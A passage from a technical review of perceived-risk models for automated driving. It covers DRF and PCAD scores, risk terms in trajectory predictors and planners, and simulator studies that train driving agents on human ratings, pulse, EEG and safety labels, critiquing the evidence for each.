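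The researchers took the highest DRF score from each pass through a sector, grouped passes with similar scores, and calculated the share of risky passes in each group. On the bends, this share rose from zero at the lowest scores to almost one at the highest, and an S-shaped curve fitted the averages with an r² of 0.98. For the parked van, r² was 0.59.

The 0.98 is less impressive than it looks because it comes from fitting a curve with four adjustable constants to 14 averages condensed from 855 passes. The fit shows that complaints become more common as the score rises, but not how well the score predicts one driver's reaction to one bend. The van result is weaker still, with four constants fitted to eight averages.

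The scores for individual sectors are more convincing. The sharpest bend got a low score because the car slowed down for it. Two other sectors got high scores because the car ran close to the curb, which several drivers complained about.

The junction results were inconclusive because the score never rose very high there. Even so, five of the eight drivers complained or took over at a junction when the score was low. Junctions have a lot of open tarmac, to which the map assigns zero cost, while a human driver worries about traffic that might appear. Kolekar and colleagues warn that the current model could make a car speed up at junctions.

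The team had also planned to compare six ways of driving, two of which used the DRF model. The car couldn't reproduce the planned trajectories, so they dropped the comparison. Their study therefore gives some evidence that the score follows drivers' complaints, but none that people prefer a car that keeps the score low.

### Potential collision avoidance difficulty

The DRF ignores the speed of other vehicles, so a car 10 metres ahead gets the same score whether it is pulling away or braking hard. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* proposes potential collision avoidance difficulty (PCAD), a formula that includes these speeds. It builds on Fuller's theory that people's feeling of risk reflects how difficult the driving task is. PCAD measures difficulty as the smallest change in velocity that would take the car off a collision course.

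The model first checks for a collision course using a rule familiar to pilots. If another vehicle stays in the same direction from you and keeps getting closer, you are going to collide. PCAD applies this rule to the corners of both vehicles, because cars have width. All the velocities at which the car would avoid a collision make up the safe set V. The avoidance difficulty A is the distance from the car's current velocity v_s to the nearest velocity in that set:

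A = min ‖v − v_s‖, over all v in V

Suppose you are driving at 60 km/h and a car 50 metres ahead is doing 30 km/h. You will reach it in six seconds, so if both cars are two metres wide, drifting sideways at 0.33 m/s is enough to miss it. Matching its speed would take a larger change, 8.3 m/s, so the nearest safe velocity is 0.33 m/s away. If the gap is 10 metres, the nearest safe velocity is about 1.6 m/s away, so the difficulty is five times as high.

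This calculation includes only one other vehicle, so a sideways escape counts as easy even if a lorry is in the next lane. The paper suggests combining the safe sets for several vehicles, or adding up the risks, but does not test either approach.

**Perceived velocities.** If you follow a car at exactly its own speed, A is zero however close you are. Most people would still feel uneasy at 100 km/h with a 10-metre gap. PCAD therefore replaces each vehicle's velocity v with a perceived velocity:

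v′ = v + acceleration · t_a + v_I

Because of the acceleration term, the risk rises as soon as the car ahead brakes, before its speed has changed much. The last term, v_I, is an "imaginary velocity" that accounts for possible hazards, such as the other driver braking suddenly or your own car drifting. The model represents these possibilities with a bell curve and uses their average effect in the most dangerous direction, as if the two vehicles were moving towards each other.

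The full formula also includes the car's own speed, since faster crashes are worse:

R = A(positions, v′ of both vehicles) · (own speed / reference speed)^α

The reference speed can be the speed limit. With α = 0.52, the value the researchers fitted to one dataset, driving at half the reference speed multiplies the risk by 0.7.

The researchers fitted PCAD's parameters to people's ratings in two simulator experiments. He and colleagues' experiment with merging and braking cars supplied 414 ratings, and the experiment with 77 obstacle positions supplied 2,496. In both datasets, PCAD explained 90% of the variation in average ratings between events (adjusted R² of 0.90). Without the terms that account for uncertainty about what might happen, it explained 58% for merging and 81% for obstacles.

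The fit to individual ratings was much looser. The table gives root mean square errors on a ten-point scale. "Regression" is a simple formula that the same team had developed from the merging data.

| Test data | Parameters fitted to | PCAD | DRF | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Merging | 2.25 | 2.58 | 2.18 |
| Merging | Obstacles | 2.37 | 5.14 | 7.72 |
| Obstacles | Obstacles | 2.27 | 2.17 | 3.20 |
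| Obstacles | Merging | 2.28 | 3.19 | 3.20 |

On each dataset, the model originally built from that data did slightly better than PCAD. But PCAD's error hardly changed when its parameters came from the other experiment, while the DRF's error doubled in one case. This is the best evidence for PCAD, because a planner will constantly encounter situations that nobody has rated.

The researchers rescaled each person's ratings, and the model's output for that person, to run from 0 to 10. The test therefore doesn't show whether PCAD accurately predicts the overall level of fear.

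The PCAD study also did not test its model against the continuous pressure readings from the merging experiment, because participants pressed the sensor in a fixed pattern whatever the actual risk at that moment. The motorway study took its kernel shapes from the same experiment, so the rise and fall of its risk curves may partly reflect how participants pressed the sensor.

PCAD is also slow. One calculation on the merging data took 2.8 milliseconds on the researchers' computer. A planner that checked 64 candidate trajectories at ten time steps each would need about 1.8 seconds for one neighbouring vehicle. Faster hardware or a better search method could reduce this. The researchers suggest using PCAD as a cost or a constraint in planning, but they have not tested it in a planner.

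### Risk scores in trajectory prediction

An autonomous vehicle has to predict what other drivers will do before it can plan its own path. A driver who feels threatened may brake or swerve, so an estimate of that driver's perceived risk could improve the prediction. The formula behind the estimate can be useful even if it describes people's feelings badly, because the predictions are tested against where the other car actually goes.

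**A predictor that uses a risk field.** Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios*, adapted an existing network called Motion Transformer (MTR), which predicts several possible trajectories and a probability for each. They calculated risk by multiplying a version of the DRF by a collision cost based on impact energy. They then added this risk to the network in three ways:

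- The network receives the recent risk between the target car and each vehicle around it as an extra input.
- It makes predictions for combinations of 16 possible endpoints and three or four risk levels, so that some of its predictions are dangerous ones.
- It learns to predict the future risk as well as the future trajectory.

The researchers used no human ratings, and even the "true" risk values that the network learned to predict came from the formula. The only human data came from volunteers who drove a simulator for 22.5 hours while software made nearby cars brake or change lanes dangerously. The drives produced 1,879 usable events, of which 717 ended in a collision.

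Wang and colleagues then added the three components one at a time. The table gives results for the version with four risk levels. The errors are average displacement errors for the best of six predicted trajectories, and a "missed" collision is one that none of the six predicted.

| Version | Error, no collision | Error, collision after 2–5 s | Collisions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MTR | 0.888 m | 1.940 m | 10.3% |
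| + risk as an input | 0.843 m | 1.990 m | 11.3% |
| + risk levels | 0.784 m | 1.842 m | 9.8% |
| + predicting risk | 0.760 m | 1.891 m | 9.3% |

The risk input alone reduced the error by 5% when there was no collision, but it slightly increased the error for the later collisions, and the network missed more collisions. With all three components, the error when there was no collision was 14% lower than the original, but the network missed only one percentage point fewer collisions. That is at most seven collisions, even if the test had included all 717.

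The risk levels seem to work as intended. Of the trajectories predicted for the lowest level, 29% ended in a crash, compared with 54% for the highest. However, no experiment replaced the DRF with a simpler measure, such as time to collision, so we can't tell whether a formula designed around the driver's perception worked better than another measure of danger would have.

*A Cognitive-Driven Trajectory Prediction Model for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2024) presents a model that has a "perceived safety-aware" module, with one part for safety measures and another for driver profiles. Liao, Li and colleagues motivate the module with research on attitudes, risk tolerance and the brain, but the module itself contains only formulas and learned network weights.

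The first safety measure is time to collision (TTC), the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. Two further measures are how long the TTC stays below three seconds and how far below it falls, added up over that time. If the TTC is 4, 2.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds at four moments, each lasting 0.1 seconds, it is below three seconds for 0.3 seconds. The shortfalls are 0.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds, and multiplying each by 0.1 and adding the results gives 0.2.

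The module also has an indicator of "subjective risk perception":

R = e^(−q)

Here q is the number of seconds until two vehicles are closest to each other, if both keep their current velocity. The risk is 0.14 when q = 2 and 0.61 when q = 0.5. The formula does not include how close the vehicles will get, so a car about to overtake you with two metres to spare gets the same score as one about to hit you. Chen and colleagues' formula, fitted to drivers' answers, includes both the time and the distance.

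To profile drivers, the module treats traffic as a network that links nearby vehicles, and measures how central each vehicle is and how quickly that changes. A driver who weaves through traffic keeps getting new neighbours, so the measures change quickly. Liao and colleagues present the lack of manual labels as an advantage, but it also means that the training used no human judgements of danger.

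They tested the module's contribution by removing all or part of it. The table gives the error in predicted position five seconds ahead on NGSIM, a dataset of recorded vehicle trajectories, and HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

| Parts of the module included | NGSIM | HighD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.41 m | 0.67 m |
| Safety measures | 3.32 m | 0.58 m |
| Safety measures and driver profiles | 2.85 m | 0.45 m |

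The whole module reduced the error by 16% on NGSIM and 33% on HighD. On NGSIM, however, the safety measures alone reduced it by only 0.09 metres, out of a total reduction of 0.56 metres. The driver profiles also use the output of the safety measures, so the reduction can't be divided exactly between the two.

The module calculates everything from positions, speeds and accelerations that the rest of the model already has, so it adds no new information about what drivers feel. The improvement may come from presenting the existing information in a more useful form, or from the larger network. A fairer comparison would replace the module with another of the same size that doesn't use safety measures.

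*Minds on the Move* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, the Cognitive-Informed Transformer, which keeps the same two-part module and again requires no manual labels. The paper reports that the model's long-term predictions beat those of earlier models by 12.0% on NGSIM and 28.2% on HighD. These figures compare complete models, so they don't show how much the safety module helped. The paper also says its safety criteria can accurately reflect how people judge danger. Checking this would require asking people, as the PCAD researchers did.

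### Perceived risk as a planning cost

A bad risk formula makes a trajectory predictor less accurate, and engineers can measure this by comparing its predictions with what happened. In a planner, the formula affects which trajectory the car follows. Mistakes are harder to notice there because the car never drives the trajectories the planner rejects.

Risk Maps, a planning method from researchers at Honda, treats risk as one term in a cost function. Puphal, Flade and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, give the formula:

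C(v) = R(v) − U(v) + O(v)

The planner tries several target speeds v and chooses the one with the lowest cost. The cost combines the collision risk R, the benefit U of reaching the destination sooner, and a comfort cost O for changing speed. To calculate R, the method represents each vehicle's predicted position as a bell-shaped probability distribution and measures how much the distributions overlap. The distributions widen over time because later positions are harder to predict. The method then adds up the risk over the next eight seconds, giving less weight to later moments.

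Puphal and colleagues also developed a "perceived" version, which models how a driver may fail to notice a vehicle, misjudge its speed, or misjudge what it will do. If a motorcyclist hasn't noticed a car in the next lane, the perceived version leaves that car out and may predict that the rider will change lanes. A second model run, which includes the car, calculates how dangerous the lane change would be. If the risk is high enough, the system warns the rider.

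Here the system uses perceived risk to predict the driver's mistake and prevent a crash. A planner that only minimised perceived risk would be dangerous, because a vehicle the driver has not noticed adds nothing to it.

The model also has settings for defensive, normal and confident drivers. It multiplies the warning signal by 10 for a defensive driver and by 0.1 for a confident one. In simulations where the driver made one of the three mistakes, defensive drivers got warnings an average of 1.55 seconds earlier than with a system that ignored the driver. Earlier warnings were expected, because the researchers had chosen the settings partly to produce them. For confident drivers, the model reduced false alarms in 28% of the simulated cases, but necessary warnings came an average of 0.24 seconds later.

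The simulations included no real drivers, and the software always had correct information about which mistake the simulated driver was making. The paper recommends a user study. Until someone runs one, the settings reflect designers' assumptions about defensive and confident people.

### Limits on risk

In a weighted sum, a large enough time saving can outweigh any risk. A hard constraint prevents this by ruling out every trajectory whose risk exceeds a fixed limit.

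Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2023), in *Risk in Stochastic and Robust Model Predictive Path-Following Control*, use such a limit in model predictive control. A controller of this kind plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Theirs tries to stay close to a reference path and speed, as long as the risk R at each step k meets the condition:

R_k = expected severity of a collision ≤ ε

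The expected severity is the severity of each possible collision, weighted by its probability. It measures objective risk and was not fitted to anyone's ratings. The designer chooses the tolerance ε. A perceived-risk score could replace expected severity in the same condition.

They compared this with a "robust" controller, which accounts only for the worst possible collision. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 1% chance of a collision with a severity of 10. The expected severity is 0.1, so a limit of 0.2 on expected severity allows the manoeuvre. The robust controller uses the full 10 and rejects it. It would reject the manoeuvre even if the chance fell to 0.01%, because the worst case would be the same.

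In simulations with one moving obstacle, the robust controller was much more cautious and strayed further from its reference path. It performed poorly even when the obstacle's future position was only moderately uncertain, and it couldn't adapt to different risk tolerances. The controller that used expected severity handled this uncertainty better. A hard limit therefore doesn't have to make a car overly cautious, but the definition of risk has to account for probability.

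A patent from Motional, a driverless-car company, describes a planner whose trajectories must first meet objective safety constraints. The planner then minimises perceived risk on both sides of the vehicle.

Considering both sides matters because moving away from one object often brings the car closer to another. Suppose a car drives between a lorry and a wall with three metres of free space in total, and the perceived risk from each side is e^(−gap), with the gap in metres. This formula is an illustration and doesn't come from the patent. If the planner considered only the lorry, it would move the car right up against the wall. The combined risk from both sides is 0.69 when the car is half a metre from the wall and 0.45 when it is in the middle, so a planner that considers both chooses the middle. The patent describes a design but doesn't show that any car on the road uses it.

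### Three ways past a parked van

A delivery van has stopped on a narrow country road, just before a blind bend. The planner in the car behind it has three candidate trajectories:

- **Close pass:** squeeze past slowly, staying in the lane. The passenger sees the van's mirror go by a few centimetres from the window.
- **Wait:** stay behind the van until it moves off.
- **Wide pass:** swing out into the oncoming lane. This feels comfortable because the van is far away and no other car is in sight. But the passenger can't see around the bend.

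As in the cyclist example, the planner minimises delay plus weighted risk:

J = delay + w · perceived risk

All the numbers in the table are invented. Perceived risk runs from 0 to 10.

| | Delay | Perceived risk | Expected severity | J with w = 0.2 | J with w = 1 | J with w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 0 s | 6 | 0.0001 | **1.2** | 6 | 12 |
| Wait | 8 s | 1 | 0.0001 | 8.2 | 9 | 10 |
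| Wide pass | 1 s | 2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | **3** | **5** |

With w = 0.2, the planner chooses the close pass. An engineer who hears that passengers find this frightening might raise the weight to 1. The planner then chooses the wide pass, which feels much better but is a thousand times more dangerous. Raising the weight to 2 doesn't help, because the wide pass has the lowest cost for every weight between 0.25 and 7.

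Now suppose the planner first rejects every trajectory with an expected severity above 0.001. This rules out the wide pass and leaves the other two. With w = 1 the car squeezes past (6 against 9), and with w = 2 it waits (10 against 12). The choice switches at w = 1.6. Perceived risk now affects only the choice between two trajectories that are about equally safe, and the passenger's comfort is a good reason to prefer one of them.

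The DRF could be wrong in the same way as the passenger. Its map of the test track assigned a cost of 250 to the oncoming lane and 5,000 to a parked car, but included no traffic that might come around a corner.

The constraint works only if the estimate of objective risk includes the car that might be behind the bend. If the planner counts only the vehicles its sensors can detect, the wide pass has an expected severity close to zero and meets the limit.

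## Simulator experiments that reward a driving agent with human judgements or bodily signals

A reinforcement learning agent may take a million or more steps in training, and its reward determines which behaviours it learns. Nobody can rate that many steps, so researchers look for methods that need only a small amount of human data. They have used ratings to choose between agents trained in advance, trained networks to predict how a person's body would react, and trained agents on labelled recordings alone. All of these experiments used simulators, some of them very simple.

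### Ratings that reshape a reward

In a 2024 experiment at the University of Warwick, 124 students each steered a pedestrian across a road in a two-dimensional computer game while a car drove through. After each of 50 encounters, they rated the car's speed, position and steering from −3 (very unsafe) to +3 (very safe). The researchers call these ratings of driving quality, but the scale was about safety, so the ratings may mix the two.

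A deep Q-network (DQN) controlled the car. This is a network that estimates, for each possible action, how much total reward will follow, and the car takes the action with the highest estimate. The reward at each moment was:

r = speed / top speed + (1 − distance to destination / maximum distance) + (1 − steering angle / 2π) − 3

Each of the three terms is at most 1, so only perfect driving reaches the maximum score of 0. Hitting the pedestrian ended the episode with an infinite penalty.

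The ratings changed the reward by raising each term to a power. A good rating gave a curve that gets steeper towards the top, and a bad rating gave one that flattens out. The published powers run from −2 to 2, with 0 meaning "no change". The program presumably converts these numbers before using them, since any positive number to the power 0 is 1. If the real powers are 2 for a good rating and ½ for a bad one, raising the speed term from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.2 under the original reward, 0.36 with a power of 2 and 0.11 with a power of ½. Rating the speed as safe would therefore increase the next car's incentive to drive at top speed.

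Training a new agent between encounters would have taken too long, so the researchers reduced each of the three ratings to five levels and trained an agent in advance for each of the 5³ = 125 combinations. A participant's ratings then determined which agent drove the next car.

Over the first ten encounters, the median rating rose from −1.33 to −0.66 (p = 0.005). Ratings for position and steering improved, while the rating for speed stayed at a neutral 0. The researchers restored the original reward after every ten encounters, and ratings rose significantly in the first two rounds of ten but not in the last three. The median rating for human-driven cars was far higher, at 1.67.

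It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the ratings. No group of participants saw cars chosen at random, so people may just have got used to the game. The researchers also made the 125 agents by training the original one further, so the later cars may have improved simply because of the extra training. Participants didn't walk more confidently in front of cars they rated as safe, so their behaviour offers no supporting evidence either.

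A more basic problem is that none of the reward's terms measures the distance to the pedestrian. If a student rated the car's position as unsafe because it came too close, the rating changed the next car's incentive to approach its destination but gave it no incentive to leave more room. Ratings used in this way can only adjust terms the designers already included. To reward a car for keeping its distance without writing a formula for distance, designers need a network that predicts the human response from the scene.

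### A signal that arrives before the crash

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, built an early network of this kind, using people's pulses instead of their ratings. Two men and two women each drove for about 20 minutes in the AirSim driving simulator, looking for the exit from a maze. A sensor on one finger recorded the change in blood volume with each heartbeat.

When people are frightened, their bodies divert blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so the pulse at the fingertip gets smaller. The pulse starts to shrink when they see the danger coming. In one recording, a driver swerved to avoid an obstacle and hit a wall, and the pulse began to shrink before the impact.

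The timing helps with the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning. If the agent is penalized only for crashing, it has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused the crash, and this can take many crashes. If the reward drops as soon as the car heads for the wall, the drop comes right after the steering mistake, and it comes even when the car narrowly misses the wall, which a crash penalty ignores.

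McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the size of the pulse from the camera image, on a scale from 0 (most stressed) to 1 (calmest). They then mixed this prediction r̃ with the ordinary task reward r:

total reward = λ · r + (1 − λ) · r̃

Suppose λ is 0.25 and the task reward is 1 as long as the car keeps moving. In an open corridor where r̃ is 0.8, the total reward is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. Close to a wall, where r̃ is 0.2, it is 0.40. An agent with only the task reward would get 1 in both places until it crashed.

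The agent, again a DQN, had one of three tasks: drive fast, get far from the start, or reach a goal. In each task, a crash deducted 10 points and ended the episode. Averaged over ten training runs, agents with a suitable mixture of the task and pulse rewards learned faster than agents with only one of them. Values of λ around 0.25 worked best. With much lower values the car hardly moved, since staying still was a good way to earn the pulse reward.

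McDuff and Kapoor also trained an agent with only the pulse reward in the first episode, then reduced that reward's share to 1/N in episode N, which made it 10% by the tenth. This agent drove for longer without crashing than one with a constant λ of 0.25. The pulse reward therefore seems to be most useful at the start of training, before the agent has learned anything about walls.

McDuff and Kapoor also tested whether a simple formula would work as well as the pulse prediction. When they replaced the prediction with 1 − e^(−distance to wall), the agent scored lower and had shorter drives. This favours the pulse reward, but the comparison is fairly weak because the formula ignores the car's speed and direction.

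It is less clear that the network had learned to predict anyone's pulse. Its error on unseen parts of the recordings was 0.115 for all four drivers together, compared with about 0.325 for random guesses, which are a weak baseline. If the guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their squared error is 1/12 plus the squared error of always answering 0.5. For the first driver, random guesses had an error of 0.339, so always answering 0.5 would give √(0.339² − 1/12), or about 0.18. The network's error for that driver was 0.19. It did clearly better than a constant 0.5 for two of the other three drivers. The reported driving results use the first driver's network, although the researchers say that the others gave similar results.

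The reward may also have worked partly because the prediction r̃ is never negative, so it adds something at every step that the car survives. Even a constant r̃ would encourage the agent to avoid crashing. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the wall-distance formula also adds something at every step and did worse. The experiment didn't include an agent trained with a constant bonus, which would have settled the question.

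### Brain responses compared with pairwise choices

Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They recruited 32 people to drive in virtual reality with a steering wheel and pedals. They excluded 12 who had motion sickness or weren't engaged enough in the task, and analysed data from the other 20.

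In the main scenario, participants followed a car that braked without warning every few seconds, while another car followed close behind them. The researchers looked for the P3, a peak in brain activity 300 to 500 milliseconds after an unexpected event. They labelled the response to each braking event as strong or weak, using a threshold of 1.7 microvolts, chosen partly because it split the training examples in half. Like the labels based on the 5% cut-off in the Nagoya study, these labels are relative, so about half the responses count as "strong" however dangerous the driving was.

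A small network then learned to predict the label from a short sequence of images, with 82% accuracy. This approach needs only the images while the agent is running, whereas an earlier one needed someone to wear electrodes. The supplement to *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* reports 80% accuracy with a single image, so most of the information the network uses must be visible in a still picture, such as the distance to the car ahead.

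The predicted probability p of a strong response goes into the reward as a penalty:

r = −p − 100 · [collision] − ω · [nearly stationary] + δ · gap

The brackets equal 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise, ω and δ are weights, and the gap term rewards a good following distance. Twenty steps with p = 0.9 subtract 18 points from the agent's reward, compared with 2 points when p = 0.1. As with the pulse-based reward, the agent gets feedback before any collision.

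Zhuang and colleagues trained the agent in the CARLA driving simulator with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. The agent controlled only the accelerator and brake. They tested it on emergency braking and on a left turn across traffic, in towns not used for training.

The researchers compared the agent rewarded with brain responses to several other agents. For one of these, three people watched pairs of two-second clips and chose the better one, or said they couldn't tell. They made 2,000 comparisons in about 10 hours, which the researchers used to train a Bradley-Terry reward model. Comparing this agent with the first shows whether using brain responses is better than simply asking people.

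The table gives driving scores. A driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.6 for each collision. Each figure is the average of five training runs, followed by the spread.

| Agent | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 without human data | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| TD3 with a limit on collisions | 35 ± 34 | 32 ± 22 |
| TD3 with human driving in its practice data | 44 ± 29 | 31 ± 30 |
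| TD3 that starts by copying human drivers | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| TD3 with rewards from pairwise choices | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| TD3 with rewards from brain responses | **79 ± 31** | **57 ± 10** |

The brain-response agent had the highest average in both scenarios, but five runs are very few when the results vary this much. It led pairwise choices by 13 points in emergency braking and 8 points in the left turn. If the spreads are standard deviations, the standard errors of those leads are about 22 and 13 points, so either lead could easily be due to chance. The improvement over TD3 without human data is much more convincing in emergency braking, where it was 63 points, but not in the left turn, where it was 12.

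The comparison also used brain responses from 20 people but choices from only three. Brain recordings spare people from answering questions, but someone has to fit 64 electrodes to each participant, and more than a third of this study's participants produced no usable data.

Zhuang and colleagues say that their predictor is specific to each scenario. A car that meets cyclists, junctions and roadworks on one trip would need a more general network, or a separate one for each situation and a way to switch between them.

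### Arousal is not danger

Bodily signals have advantages over ratings because they are continuous, don't interrupt the driver, and don't require anyone to decide whether a moment was a 3 or a 4. But a planner needs a measure of danger, and the body also reacts to other things.

In some of Zhuang and colleagues' sessions, an automated system handled the accelerator and brake, and the participants only steered. When the car ahead braked, their P3 was much smaller than when they had to brake themselves. The P3 therefore depends partly on whether the person has to act on the danger, and a passenger in an automated car never has to brake. The researchers interpret the P3 as a sign of mental effort, which fits Fuller's theory of task difficulty.

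The P3 is also a response to surprise, so dangers that build up slowly may not trigger it. A signal measured from the moment of braking would miss most of a minute of tailgating.

A shrinking pulse isn't specific to risk either. McDuff and Kapoor treat their prediction only as an indicator of situations linked to high arousal. Two of their four drivers found the maze very stressful, but the stress could have come from the walls or from not finding the exit. Some signals don't follow felt risk at all, as *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* shows.

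Even a perfect measure of fear would miss dangers the person hasn't noticed. An agent trained on the pulse of the passenger behind the parked van would learn to take the wide pass.

This matters less when the signal isn't used as the reward. *Embodied Cognition Augmented End2End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses EEG to shape the visual features of a driving network, so the car isn't directly rewarded for keeping people calm.

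### Asking about safety separately

People can report details that their pulse doesn't show, such as whether a drive was slow but safe. A single overall preference between two drives loses these details. If someone prefers a cautious drive to a fast one, the preference doesn't show whether the fast drive was dangerous or merely unpleasant. If both drives were dangerous, training still treats the preferred one as an example to follow.

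Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore ask a human labeller two questions. Their method, PreSa, learns from a fixed set of recorded drives. The labeller watches pairs of short recordings and picks the one that shows better performance on the task. In a separate run, with the recordings in a new random order, the labeller marks each one as safe or unsafe. Separating the runs makes it less likely that one answer influences the other.

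The safety labels can show whether a drive is acceptable at all, which pairwise choices can't.

**How the training works.** PreSa has no separate reward model. It first trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to copy the recorded drives. It then adjusts this reference policy to fit the human answers. Leaving out a scaling constant and the discount, each recording gets the score:

score = Σ ln [π(action) / π_ref(action)]

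Here π is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, and π_ref is the same probability for the reference policy. The score is positive if the new policy is more likely than the reference policy to drive as recorded.

Suppose a recording has three steps, and the new policy is twice as likely as the reference to take each action. The recording's score is 3 · ln 2, or about 2.1. A second three-step recording, where the new policy is half as likely as the reference to take each action, scores about −2.1. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 98% probability that people prefer the first recording. If the labeller did prefer the first, the policy already fits that answer well. If the labeller preferred the second, training will change the policy a lot.

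The safety labels use a similar formula, but compare each recording with the average score instead of with another recording:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − average score))

If the average is 0, the first recording has an 89% probability of being safe. If the labeller called it unsafe, the policy gives that label a probability of 11%, and training makes the policy less likely to drive that way.

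PreSa combines the two by fitting the preferences as well as possible, subject to a constraint:

average P(correct safety label) ≥ δ

To enforce this, the algorithm multiplies any shortfall by a weight ν and adds the result to the training loss. If δ is 0.95 and the average is 0.89, the shortfall is 0.06, so the algorithm raises ν. It lowers ν once the constraint is met. The designer sets the target δ and the algorithm finds the weight, so the designer doesn't have to guess it the way the engineer had to guess w in the van example.

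The target is still weaker than the limit on expected severity that rules out the wide pass, because the target applies only to the average over the recordings. The policy can get a few recordings badly wrong and still meet it.

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa with human answers on two tasks in a simple driving simulator, an intersection and a U-turn. They compared it with a policy trained only on people's answers about which recording was better overall, and with Safe RLHF, which learns separate models of reward and cost before it trains the policy. Human evaluators then watched drives by each policy. The table gives the percentage of drives they considered safe.

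| Method | Intersection | U-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preferences only | 80% | 73% |
| Safe RLHF | 70% | 55% |
| PreSa | **87%** | **83%** |

The evaluators also thought PreSa did the tasks best, but they saw only 10 drives per method across three training runs. Even if this means 30 drives for each task, the difference between 87% and 80% is two drives. PreSa was also trained on more information, since each pair of recordings came with a preference and two safety labels instead of a single preference. A fairer test would have trained the other policy on more overall preferences.

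Better evidence comes from nine tasks in MetaDrive, another driving simulator. A program supplied the preferences and safety labels from the simulator's records, and the simulator measured the results. Scores are normalised so that a cost above 1 counts as unsafe. PreSa averaged a reward of 0.32 and a cost of 0.51, and its cost stayed below the limit in all nine tasks. Safe RLHF had a slightly higher average reward, 0.37, but an average cost of 1.25. When Gong and colleagues merged the preference and safety labels into a single label, "safe and preferred" or not, the average cost was only 0.09, mainly because the agent achieved almost nothing, with a reward of about zero.

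Preferences between unsafe drives were also useful. When the researchers removed every pair in which the preferred recording was unsafe, the average reward across eight simulated robot tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.05, and the average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. The agent apparently learns from knowing which of two bad attempts was better, as long as another label marks both as bad.

**Safety as a reason for a preference.** Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) separate safety from performance in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They trained a car in a racing game, where driving on the grass counted as unsafe. The labeller first judged whether each of two clips was safe, and chose between them only if both were. The reward model's target was 1 when a safe clip beat an unsafe one, and 0.75 when one safe clip was preferred to another.

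The effect follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. With a target of 0.75, the error is smallest when the scores differ by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. If the target is 1, the error keeps falling as the difference grows, so training keeps pushing the scores of the safe and unsafe clips further apart. The reward model therefore learns to score driving on grass much lower than driving slowly.

With 500 questions, this car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on ordinary preferences. It also slowed down for bends and covered less of the track. Each question took about 7.9 seconds, compared with 7.1 for an ordinary preference, so collecting the extra information added little time.

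### Who grades the finished driver

Gong and colleagues' evaluators did not know which method had produced each drive, which prevents favouritism but not errors that the evaluators share with the labellers. If both groups think that cutting across oncoming traffic is safe as long as nobody gets hit, the labellers will teach the agent to do it and the evaluators will rate it highly. Collisions are easy to count in a simulator, and reporting them alongside the ratings would have provided an independent check. In the racing game, a program counted the steps on grass, so the result didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the trained agent.

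The racing study also shows how a labeller's standards can affect the driving. A second person went through all 600 questions from the study. Among the questions that neither person skipped, the two disagreed on 2% of those with an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. The car trained on the second person's answers also stayed off the grass, but it drove near the edge slightly more often. Kazantzidis and colleagues think this is because the second labeller accepted most borderline cases as safe. That labeller would probably also have judged the car's driving near the edge to be safe.

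Wrong answers do the most harm when the question involves an unsafe clip. The car trained with safety reasons got only a little worse when the researchers changed 60% of the answers to questions without an unsafe clip, but it failed when they changed about 15% of the answers to questions with one. Two labellers who agree 98% of the time seem to have an error rate well below 15%, but their agreement rate wouldn't show mistakes they both make.

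People's choices also depend on what they believe about the car. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed this in a simulated driving experiment in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for error.

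After attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers analysed 138 of the 259 participants, 46 per group. People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more strongly than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small: a randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the good-driving group about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either. The analysis used only answers that people were extremely confident about, so the effect on less confident answers could be different.

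The clips were equally safe or unsafe whichever video people had watched, so the labels partly reflected what people expected the car to do next. Such labels can be useful if the expectation is right, because a tight manoeuvre is a bad example for an agent that will perform it clumsily. Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of wrong expectations with simulated labellers in a small grid world with cliffs. When the agent made a random move half the time, labels from a labeller who wrongly expected perfect control led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for one who knew about the random moves. An agent with perfect control had a return of 7.92 when the labeller knew this, but only 3.47 when an overcautious labeller expected it to move at random half the time.

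## How Waymo's raters score trajectories and how the score is computed

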